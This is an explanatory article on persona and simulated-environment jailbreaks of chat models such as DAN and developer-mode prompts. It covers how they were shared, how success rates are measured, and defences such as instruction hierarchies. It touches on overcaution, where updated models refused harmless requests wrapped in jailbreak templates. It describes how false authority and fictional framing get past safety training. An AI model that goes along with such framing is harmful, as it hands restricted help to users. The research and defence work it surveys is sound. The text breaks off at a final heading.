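# Persona and Virtual-Environment Jailbreaks of Chat Models, and the Automated Fuzzing of Safety Training

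## What a jailbreak is and how it is measured

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Its developer uses safety training to teach it to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user sends) that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's first release. Many popular ones give the model a character to play, or tell it that it is running in a special mode or on a pretend machine where its usual rules don't apply. Researchers have collected these prompts, measured how often they succeed, and written software that varies them automatically to test how well safety training works.

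### From text predictor to chat model

A chat model starts out as a large language model trained to predict text. During pretraining, it processes books, news articles, code and forum conversations, predicting the next word at each point. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

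The result is a base model, which continues any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how to get a crude assistant out of it with no further training. The prompt is a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", with a request in the user's turn, and the model continues it with the Assistant's reply.

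Developers then train the model on such dialogues. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why jailbreaks work, lists three aims of this whole process: predicting text, following instructions, and safety. Instruction training makes the model more likely to do what the user asked, and safety training makes it more likely to refuse requests the developer wants refused. The training signal comes from people or an AI model comparing replies and marking the better one. The stages overlap in practice, and they change which replies are likely rather than giving the model a list of forbidden topics to look up.

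Pretraining also explains why a chat model can play characters. To predict the next line of a story, a model needs some representation of what the people in it want and know. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model continues a story in which someone asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that the colleague wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of both people's aims. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas and argue that the helpful Assistant is another persona, which later training refines.

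They do not claim the idea is original, and they say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that the account may fit less well as developers put more effort into the later stages of training. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a similar account, comparing a chat model to an improvising performer with no script and no single part fixed in advance, only a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

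On either account, a request to speak as a ship's cook from 1850 is ordinary, and people want this kind of role-play. *AgentGroupChat* (2024) lists education, therapy and entertainment among its purposes, and *Character-LLM* (2023) adds characters in video games and simulations of social behaviour. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes using a role to make the model's side of a conversation sound more human, and also to have the model talk about a character without playing it.

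Some researchers train models specifically for role-play. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one dataset of more than 50,000 rounds of dialogue for anime characters and another that covers 4,000 characters. An earlier survey, *The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), reports a tension between role-play and ordinary assistant training, in that more helpful models are worse at playing characters. So a developer who trained a model to refuse all role-play would block many legitimate uses, and a user's request for a character reveals little about the user's intent.

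### Template, question, persona, environment

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak precisely enough to test for one. They start with a prompt P that asks for "restricted behavior", meaning anything the developer trained the model to avoid. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by sending a modified prompt P′ instead.

Wei and colleagues sorted every reply into refusal, on-topic answer or unclear. Their example of an unclear reply is a model explaining bath bombs to someone who asked about bombs. They did not grade on-topic answers for accuracy, so a useless answer counted as much as a good one. Their definition of a jailbreak also includes failed attempts, whereas the word commonly means a prompt that works.

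A jailbreak gets a model to competently do something it would otherwise decline to do. This differs from the older attacks on machine learning in which a small change to an input makes a system err, for example by mislabelling a picture.

The attacker in this definition has black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's weights. Wei and colleagues also ruled out changes to earlier messages and to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation). This attacker has roughly the same access as an ordinary customer, which makes results obtained this way more worrying than results that need privileged access.

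A jailbreak prompt often has two parts. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the reusable text the jailbreak template and the harmful request the question. The templates they collected describe a scenario, then leave a slot for the question. Any question fits any template's slot, so a tester can hold the questions fixed and measure what a template adds.

There are two kinds of make-believe templates. A persona prompt tells the model to speak as a given character. Most persona prompts, such as the ship's cook, are harmless. A simulated-environment prompt tells the model that it is running in a special mode or machine where its usual rules don't apply, though the model may still speak as the ordinary assistant.

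The distinction is not standard. Wei and colleagues count developer-mode prompts as role-play, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, put role-play and templates in a single category. Real prompts also often combine the two. The distinction still seems worth keeping, since the two kinds plausibly call for different remedies. A model that keeps its own character under pressure may still accept a false statement about the mode it is running in.

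### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test questions that receive an answer counted as harmful when a given attack is used. If a tester puts a template around 100 questions and the model gives harmful answers to 20, the attack success rate is 20%. If the model gives harmful answers to 5 of the same 100 questions without the template, the template accounts for only 15 of those 20 percentage points.

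Maple and colleagues call this difference a "resilience gap", the share of safe replies without the attack minus the share with it. Here that is 95% − 80% = 15 points. This is a net figure. For example, if the model refused 2 of the 5 questions that it had answered without the template, then the template must have led it to answer 17 that it had refused.

Without this control a success rate can mislead badly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran several attacks on three small open models with the same 50 harmful requests, and ran the bare requests as well. One of the attacks was a template that wraps the request in a science-fiction story. One of their automatic judges gave these rates:

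| Model | Bare request | Science-fiction template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

The template had similar success rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna, but its increase over the control was large for Llama 2 and fairly small for Vicuna, which had weak safety training to begin with. The numbers are small (8 points is 4 requests), and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The results also depend on the choice of judge, since another judge in the same study counted no successes for this template.

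Maple and colleagues found the same thing in the larger benchmark, which tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 264 requests in eleven categories of harm. Across the eleven attacks they reported, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the bare requests to 18.65% under attack. The rate on the bare requests was therefore about three-fifths of the rate under attack.

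Under attack, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The attacks therefore account for nearly all of the first category's final rate and none of the second's, though the two final rates are similar. Role-play and template attacks had the highest average rate of unsafe replies of any attack type, 35.7%. The absolute rates are rough, because the automatic judge made many errors when Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels.

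Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Their safety training may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything resembling a jailbreak, even harmless prompts. Another possibility is that the judge misclassified the replies. Maple and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations, so a small increase in unsafe replies under attack, or even a decrease, is weak evidence that a model is safe.

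A no-attack control is also useful only if the questions are ones a model should refuse. On the 32 requests that Wei and colleagues took from developers' own safety tests, GPT-4 answered one (3%) without an attack and Claude v1.3 answered none, as expected for restricted questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a large comparison of jailbreaks whose no-attack rates ran from 31% to 52%. The rates were this high partly because many of the 160 "harmful" questions were innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them was not a safety failure.

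The way requests are selected can raise or lower the baseline. For a second set of 317 requests, Wei and colleagues kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused, so the control is close to zero by construction. Maple and colleagues kept requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve models in a screening round, which accounts for some of their 11.08% baseline.

The control also needs as many tries as the attack. Chat models pick their words partly at random, and the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the attack success rate usually counts goals and not attacks: a question goes down as a success if any one of the allowed tries gets through. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

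1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%, even though the prompt is no more effective on any single try.

The effect in practice is large. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 questions from the comparison they had criticised and sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set high. They recorded at least one success on 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two judges differed, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the 17 methods seem to add little beyond what repeated sampling achieves.

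Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that their judge counted no successes when they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once without a jailbreak prompt, but at least one success for half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times. A laxer judge, which only checked for stock refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The researchers suggest that safety training makes harmful replies improbable without removing them, which fits how developers train models to refuse.

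Developers run such tests as part of red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults, and they train later versions against what they find. A single success is enough for that purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and do not object to it. Success rates become necessary for comparisons, as when a developer decides whether a new version is fit for release, a company chooses between models, a regulator wants evidence, or a researcher claims that one attack or defence beats another.

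Publishing the results is also risky because people can misuse a working template. Wei and colleagues informed OpenAI and Anthropic before release and left their strongest prompts out of the paper. Maple and colleagues withhold all of their prompts, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers cannot tune a model to the test. They keep the full records for authorised auditors.

Writing jailbreak templates by hand takes skill and time, and developers keep releasing new model versions that need testing. Yu and colleagues therefore turned to fuzzing, which means testing a system with many automatically varied inputs and keeping those that expose a fault. They started with templates that people had already written and posted on the internet.

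## "Do Anything Now" and the prompts shared online in 2023

The best known of these templates is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student posted the first version on a Reddit forum in December 2022. He had seen other users get ChatGPT to imitate a computer terminal or a teenager, and wanted to find out how strict its restrictions were. Others copied his prompt and posted the replies, which included a theory about who shot President Kennedy and a description of how to cause someone pain.

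Within days, some users found the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI was closing the loophole, but OpenAI declined to comment on DAN. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions, reaching DAN 5.0 by February 2023. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted jailbreak terms in about 66,000 posts from two Reddit forums as of March 2023 and found that most of the discussion was about DAN.

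Many of the people involved were hobbyists. A computer science student, Alex Albert, ran a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors posted templates and voted on how well they worked. He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). OpenAI told Metz that it learned from such attempts, though it might suspend or ban people who kept making them. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected a race in which model updates would disable some jailbreaks and users would find new ones.

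Posts like these are poor evidence of how often a jailbreak works, because people mostly post their successes. In *Do Anything Now* (2023, revised 2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected the prompts systematically and tested them.

### Collecting and sorting the prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks.

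The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag on a post. To check the labels, three people independently classified a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. The 1,405 prompts are therefore ones that people meant as jailbreaks, whether or not they worked.

The prompts came from 803 user accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 over 250 days. Most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three-quarters appeared on websites that collect prompts.

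Many of the 1,405 prompts are edited copies of one another, so Shen and colleagues grouped them by textual similarity. They calculated each pair's similarity from the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, which kept about 4,500 of nearly a million possible links. They then used an algorithm to look for groups of prompts with more links among themselves than chance would produce.

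Shen and colleagues found 131 groups of prompts, which they call communities. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140. About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and edit the prompts that work, which would explain the difference, but in their tests a prompt's popularity only weakly predicted its success.

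Shen and colleagues group the original DAN prompt and its close variants into a community they call "Basic", the earliest and most widespread in their data. Its first prompt dates from 8 January 2023, so their collection seems to have missed the December post. By 9 February, variants had reached other Reddit forums and Discord. The last variant dates from 11 October 2023, and the researchers think OpenAI's repeated fixes may be why the community died out.

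DAN prompts continued after "Basic" ended, however. The method groups prompts by wording and not by idea, so a thorough rewrite of DAN is placed in a different community. "DAN" is among the top ten keywords of four of the 11 largest communities. Another of the 11, "Advanced", combines several techniques, including the claim that ChatGPT is in a developer mode. Its prompts are on average more than twice as long as those in "Basic".

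The collection is also biased against prompts that communities kept private, and this bias is hard to correct. One community's prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its members asked each other to keep them off public sites, where OpenAI might notice them. If other communities were more successful at this, their prompts are missing from the data.

### How often the prompts worked

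For the test questions, Shen and colleagues took 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, such as fraud, malware and tailored legal advice. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each and reviewed the results by hand. From each of the 11 largest communities they chose five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random. They put every question into every prompt five times, which gives

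13 scenarios × 30 questions × 55 prompts × 5 repeats = 107,250 samples

for each of six models. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak, as a control.

There were too many replies to label by hand, so a language model, ChatGLM, was given 15 labelled examples and used to classify whether each reply answered the question. It agreed with human labels on 89.8% of a sample of 400. The error rates that Shen and colleagues report imply that it counted roughly one in seven of the replies that did not answer the question as successes. Some of the measured success rates are below 1%, so it seldom made this mistake with plain refusals, and the errors probably lie in replies that only half answer the question. ChatGLM was also one of the six models tested, so it classified its own replies.

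The table gives the average attack success rate over the 13 scenarios.

| Model | No jailbreak | Mean of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Shen and colleagues counted each reply separately, so repeated sampling does not inflate these figures. The best prompt's 99.8% on GPT-3.5 is based on 1,950 replies, too many for the result to be due to chance. Fifteen of the 55 prompts scored above 95% on that model. Jailbreaks made almost no difference on Dolly, a Databricks model with little safety training, because it answered most questions without them.

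GPT-3.5 answered a surprising 41% of supposedly forbidden questions when asked directly, but this average combines two very different sets of scenarios. In six of them (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), it answered about 9% without a jailbreak and 60% with one, a gain of 51 points. In the other seven, which include political lobbying and legal, financial and health advice, the rate rose from 69% to 76%. OpenAI's policy prohibited those uses, but the model evidently had little training to refuse them. The overall gain of 27.5 points therefore understates the prompts' effect on questions the model had been trained to refuse.

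In a few scenarios, the jailbreaks lowered the share of questions the models answered. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the political lobbying questions when asked directly and 89.6% with a jailbreak. For Google's PaLM 2, the rate fell from 98.7% to 72.3%. Shen and colleagues read the replies and found that the main cause was badly designed prompts. For example, one prompt gave the model an erotic role, and the model then declined to write campaign emails because they were not part of that role.

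Less popular prompts did nearly as well. In a random sample of 129 from the smaller communities, the mean success rate on GPT-3.5 was 64.4%, and 16 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time. Jailbreaks were on average 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts, but the correlation between length and success was weak and not statistically significant.

Other tests from the time had less dramatic results. In *MasterKey* (2023), researchers tried 85 existing jailbreak prompts and checked the replies by hand. The average success rate was 21.12% on GPT-3.5, but only 0.4% on Google's Bard and 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat, even after the researchers replaced ChatGPT's name in the prompts with the other product's name. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, stress how well prompts written for ChatGPT worked on other models.

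The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues based their claim about other models on the best prompts, and the average prompt gained less than 3 points on PaLM 2. Their 55 prompts also came from large communities, where some weak prompts had already dropped out, and models answered many of their questions even without a jailbreak. Bard and Bing Chat were finished products and may have had filters that a bare model lacks. The scoring method probably matters too. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a stricter method, found that existing ones significantly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgement.

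Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million real conversations for *WildChat* between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for their transcripts. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. DAN had the most users (531 people, who used it 2,337 times) but the lowest success rate of the seven most common jailbreaks, at 15.83%, compared with 38% to 71% for the other six.

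This ranking is weak evidence of how well DAN got around safety training. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when either of two classifiers flagged the reply as toxic, so a calm answer to a question about fraud would not count. Several of the other prompts, judging by their names, were for writing erotica, which such classifiers readily flag. Using a different classifier, Shen and colleagues found toxicity in only 0.01% of the replies to "Basic" prompts, compared with more than 22% for a community whose prompts require swearing.

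### The update of November 2023

OpenAI keeps dated versions of its models available, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Mean of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version was hardly any better at resisting the prompts than the March one. In the November version, 70.9% of the prompts (39 of 55) had a success rate below 10%, including the ones that had previously worked best. The average success rate of prompts from the smaller communities fell from 64.4% to 16.2%, though three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

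The model had become much more cautious about the templates but not about the questions themselves, since the first column hardly changed. Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the templates that no longer worked, and the model refused those as well. They infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts without announcing it. From outside, they could not tell whether this was further safety training on known jailbreaks or a separate filter.

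Small wording changes restored much of the lost effectiveness, raising the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7% and the average from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%. The safeguard seems to have depended heavily on the exact text of prompts already in circulation. It still has some value because most people who use a jailbreak copy it, but it offers limited protection against someone willing to edit the prompt. Reddit users had been editing DAN since its first weeks.

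### Filters and harmless role-play

A developer can also add a filter without changing the model. Shen and colleagues tested three filters available in 2023 on the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the reply for categories such as hate and violence. The OpenChatKit moderation model checks the question and the reply together, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails has a language model check the question before the chat model answers.

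On average, the three reduced the success rate by 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 68.5%. These were early tools, and the results don't apply to the guard classifiers that developers built later.

OpenAI's tool did much better against the single most effective prompt, cutting its success rate by 43.1 percentage points. But the largest reductions were for health, legal and financial questions, which the tool has no categories for. It was probably reacting to the tone of the replies rather than the advice in them. Shen and colleagues also found that a reply telling the user how to produce hateful material could pass because it contained little openly hateful language. They suspect that such classifiers are limited by their training examples.

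An alternative is to look for the jailbreak in the user's prompt. The November update suggests that a filter that compares wording will miss rewritten versions, so a filter could compare meaning instead. To examine how well this might work, Shen and colleagues used a model that turns each text into 384 numbers and gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They then projected all the prompts onto a two-dimensional map.

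Most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. The researchers read these nearby prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a fictional character. A jailbreak such as DAN is therefore similar in overall meaning to a harmless request for role-play, and a filter strict enough to catch the jailbreak will tend to block the harmless request too. A simple comparison of meaning would struggle to separate them, but another kind of detector might still be able to, because a flat map discards most of the information in the 384 numbers.

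A jailbreak is usually harmful because of the request inside it, which may be a small part of a long text. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which develops a method for detecting concealed jailbreaks, separates a prompt's goal from its framing. In one of its examples, the goal is advice on protecting one's own work from piracy. The framing is a film script in one version and a documentary drama in another, with an assurance that everything is fictional. Both prompts look like jailbreaks but are harmless, so a detector that learned to react to the framing would misclassify them.

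### DAN on later models

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested the DAN template from Shen and colleagues' paper on six models. They used 100 harmful requests, made five attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. The control also had five attempts.

| Model | Bare request | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 58% | 95% |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16% | 57% |
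| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% |

DAN did worse than asking directly on the three proprietary models. Luo and Han suggest that developers now train their models against fixed personas, which fits GPT-3.5's behavior in November 2023, when the template itself had become a reason to refuse. The differences for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are only a few requests, but the study's other persona prompts show the same pattern on both models.

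Old jailbreaks can still work on some open-weight models. DAN raised the success rate on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, by 41 points, but had almost no effect on the older Llama 2. Anyone who has downloaded Vicuna can also keep running the 2023 version, regardless of what its developers have learned since.

None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026. Luo and Han left the strongest models out partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. They attribute this to the developers' extensive internal safeguards. The high success rates of 2023 are therefore very weak evidence of how a leading chat model would respond to DAN today.

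A low success rate for DAN is equally weak evidence about other jailbreaks. In the same study, a template that disguises the request differently succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 attempts at each. DAN's low rate is weak evidence even about other personas. Shen and colleagues released their prompts publicly, and researchers still use them to test safety training, as in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026). A model may pass that test because its developer trained it on these prompts or close variants. Testing whether it resists personas in general requires persona prompts that the developer has not seen.

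## Prompts that simulate a developer mode or a virtual machine

The student who posted the first DAN prompt had seen other users get ChatGPT to imitate a computer terminal. One such user was Jonas Degrave, who told ChatGPT to act as a Linux shell, a program that runs typed commands and shows the results as text. Willison (2022), who linked to Degrave's account on 5 December 2022, found the replies surprisingly realistic, even as the commands grew more complex. Degrave eventually used the pretend machine to send requests to an imagined copy of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT made up those answers too.

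ChatGPT produced all of this by predicting what a real Linux machine would have printed. The experiment was harmless, since Degrave only wanted to see how much of a machine ChatGPT could imitate.

A jailbreak of this kind combines a false claim of authority with a fictional setting. The sender claims to be entitled to change the model's rules, or claims that someone with that power has already switched on a special mode. The sender also asks the model to imagine a setting where the rules don't hold, such as a simulated machine with no restrictions. Because the claim is about the real conversation and the setting is imaginary, a model could in principle reject either one and go along with the other.

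On Linux, a user who wants to run a command as administrator types sudo before it, and the system checks that the user has permission before running the command. A chat model with no equivalent check has only the text to go on, so when a user claims that a request is authorised, nothing outside the message confirms the claim.

### Ten patterns in 78 prompts

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, made an early attempt to find out which kinds of jailbreak work best. They collected 78 templates from the Jailbreak Chat website between February and April 2023. Three of the researchers classified the templates independently, starting from eight patterns in an earlier technical report. They then compared their results and revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns, in three groups:

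- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, for example by giving ChatGPT a character, but the user is still openly asking for an answer.
- Attention shifting also changes the apparent task, so that ChatGPT seems to be translating or continuing a text.
- Privilege escalation tries to remove the restrictions outright. The name comes from computer security, where it means gaining more access than the system granted.

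Developer-mode prompts belong to the third group. That group's three patterns are "sudo mode", "simulate jailbreaking", and "superior model", which appeals to the outputs of a supposedly better model.

Liu and colleagues wrote five test questions for each of eight scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They put all 40 questions into all 78 templates and ran each combination five times on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They then judged the 31,200 replies by hand.

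Two of the eight scenarios, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, turned out to be useless as tests. Both models answered every question in them, and GPT-4 did so even without a jailbreak. As in Shen and colleagues' study, such questions hide part of the templates' effect. Over all eight scenarios, GPT-4's success rate was 29.0% without a template and 74.6% with one, a gain of about 46 points. Over the other six, it was 5% (8 of 150 replies) without a template and 66% with one, a gain of about 61 points. (The paper's text gives GPT-4's average as 87.2%, but according to its tables that is GPT-3.5's.)

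The next table shows the results by pattern. They seem to be for GPT-3.5 alone, since the counts are higher than GPT-4's totals allow. The number of templates follows from the number of attempts. The last column leaves out the two scenarios that the models never refused.

| Group | Pattern | Templates | Success rate, 8 scenarios | Success rate, 6 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83% |
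| Pretending | Assumed responsibility | 62 | 88.1% | 84% |
| Pretending | Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% | 90% |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | 3 | 79.8% | 73% |
| Attention shifting | Logical reasoning | 2 | 71.8% | 62% |
| Attention shifting | Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 59% |
| Attention shifting | Translation | 1 | 89.5% | 86% |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model | 10 | 93.3% | 91% |
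| Privilege escalation | Sudo mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80% |
| Privilege escalation | Simulate jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% | 91% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that "simulate jailbreaking" and "superior model" are the most effective patterns, and offer two explanations. These prompts aim for the highest level of access, so a success gives the user more. They also usually combine privilege escalation with pretending, and Liu and colleagues think the added complexity makes them stronger.

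### Why the study can't credit one ingredient

The evidence for this ranking is weak. The 400 replies for "Simulate jailbreaking" all come from two templates. Repeating a template many times gives a good estimate of how well that template works, but little information about others of its kind. "Research experiment", a form of pretending, also has two templates and did almost as well. "Sudo mode", which is also privilege escalation, did slightly worse than ordinary role play.

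The larger difficulty is that the patterns overlap. Of the 78 templates, 76 used pretending, including 13 of the 14 that used privilege escalation. Only the remaining one, a developer-mode prompt, could show the effect of claiming authority without pretending. Even that example is doubtful, because ChatGPT had no developer mode and would have had to pretend it did.

Comparing the 13 combined templates with those that only pretend doesn't solve the problem either, because the two sets also differ in length, wording, author and date. Such differences can greatly affect how often a prompt succeeds. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of DAN and found that version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while version 9.0 succeeded in all 200. That gap is far larger than the gap of about six points between "superior model" and "character role play".

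Complexity is also a weak explanation. Liu and colleagues blame it for the poor results of "program execution", where ChatGPT sometimes explained the program without addressing the question inside it. If complexity can either raise or lower the success rate, it doesn't explain why a prompt succeeds unless we know which kind of complexity helps.

An experiment could separate the effects of false authority and fiction by testing each template in four versions: with the claim of authority, with the fictional setting, with both and with neither. The questions and the rest of the text would stay the same. Without such a test, the study supports only the conclusion that templates combining false authority with fiction worked very well on GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023. The "Advanced" community that Shen and colleagues found also combined the two.

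### Authority from the channel

Developers can counter at least the claim of authority without knowing how much it contributes. They can train the model to give a message the authority of the channel it arrived through, regardless of any authority claimed in the text.

Special markers divide a chat model's input into labelled messages. In 2024 the main types were the system message, written by whoever built the application; the user's messages; the model's own replies; and the outputs of tools, such as the text of a web page. The application's software sets the labels, so text that a user types to look like a system message still arrives as a user's message.

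Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models of the time made too little use of these labels, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the channels so that system messages take priority over user messages, and user messages over text from third parties.

A model that ranks its instruction channels should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message sets the model up as a car salesman and the user asks for replies in Spanish, the model should do both. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's instruction if it can, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

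Wallace and colleagues created training examples for both situations:

- **Compatible instructions.** They took a request such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish and split it into separate instructions. They placed these at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once.
- **Conflicting instructions.** They trained the model to give the reply it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For example, if the system message asks for a translation and the user's text contains an order, the model should translate the order.

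They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Robustness improved by up to 63% across all their main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. One of their examples resembles a developer-mode prompt. The system message contained a secret password, and the user's message included an official-looking note saying the normal rules were suspended. The ordinary model revealed the password, and the newly trained one refused.

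Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, though they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. This is weaker evidence for the instruction hierarchy than it seems, because they put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the most trusted channel. Ranking messages by channel alone would not explain why the model resisted them. The test jailbreaks may also not have been entirely new to the model, since one training example of a message to refuse is a user telling the model that it is now DAN.

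The model may instead have learned to refuse text that resembles a jailbreak. That would also explain why it refused more often than the ordinary model when a harmless request was placed in a template from Jailbreak Chat. GPT-3.5 had the same fault after its November 2023 update.

### Training against a live attacker

Later training has reduced this side effect. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI study, uses four levels: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI now reserves the system message for itself, and businesses that build on its models write developer messages.

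Guo and colleagues define the policy mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. At each level, the set of acceptable replies becomes

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model picks a reply that satisfies both instructions. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's instruction. Claiming to be the system administrator doesn't help, because the claim is part of the user's message and can't change which replies the system message allows.

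Training a model to follow the hierarchy reliably is harder than writing it down. A model may break the hierarchy because the task was too difficult, and a judge may struggle to tell whether the model handled a subtle conflict correctly. A model can also score well by refusing everything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as including a certain word. Some of the tasks are harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. During training, a second model writes the conflicting messages and revises them based on the first model's responses, so the attacks get harder as the first model improves.

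When they applied this to GPT-5-Mini, its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also improved on a test with fake system messages, which the training had not included. This test comes closest to the false authority of a developer-mode prompt. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

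The drawbacks were small. On one password test, the model still complied with about 90% of permitted requests. Its win rate against the older model o1 in a comparison of chat replies fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style also fell. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a program can't objectively judge whether an answer is harmful, the way it can check whether an answer contains a PIN.

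### The hierarchy in OpenAI's Model Spec

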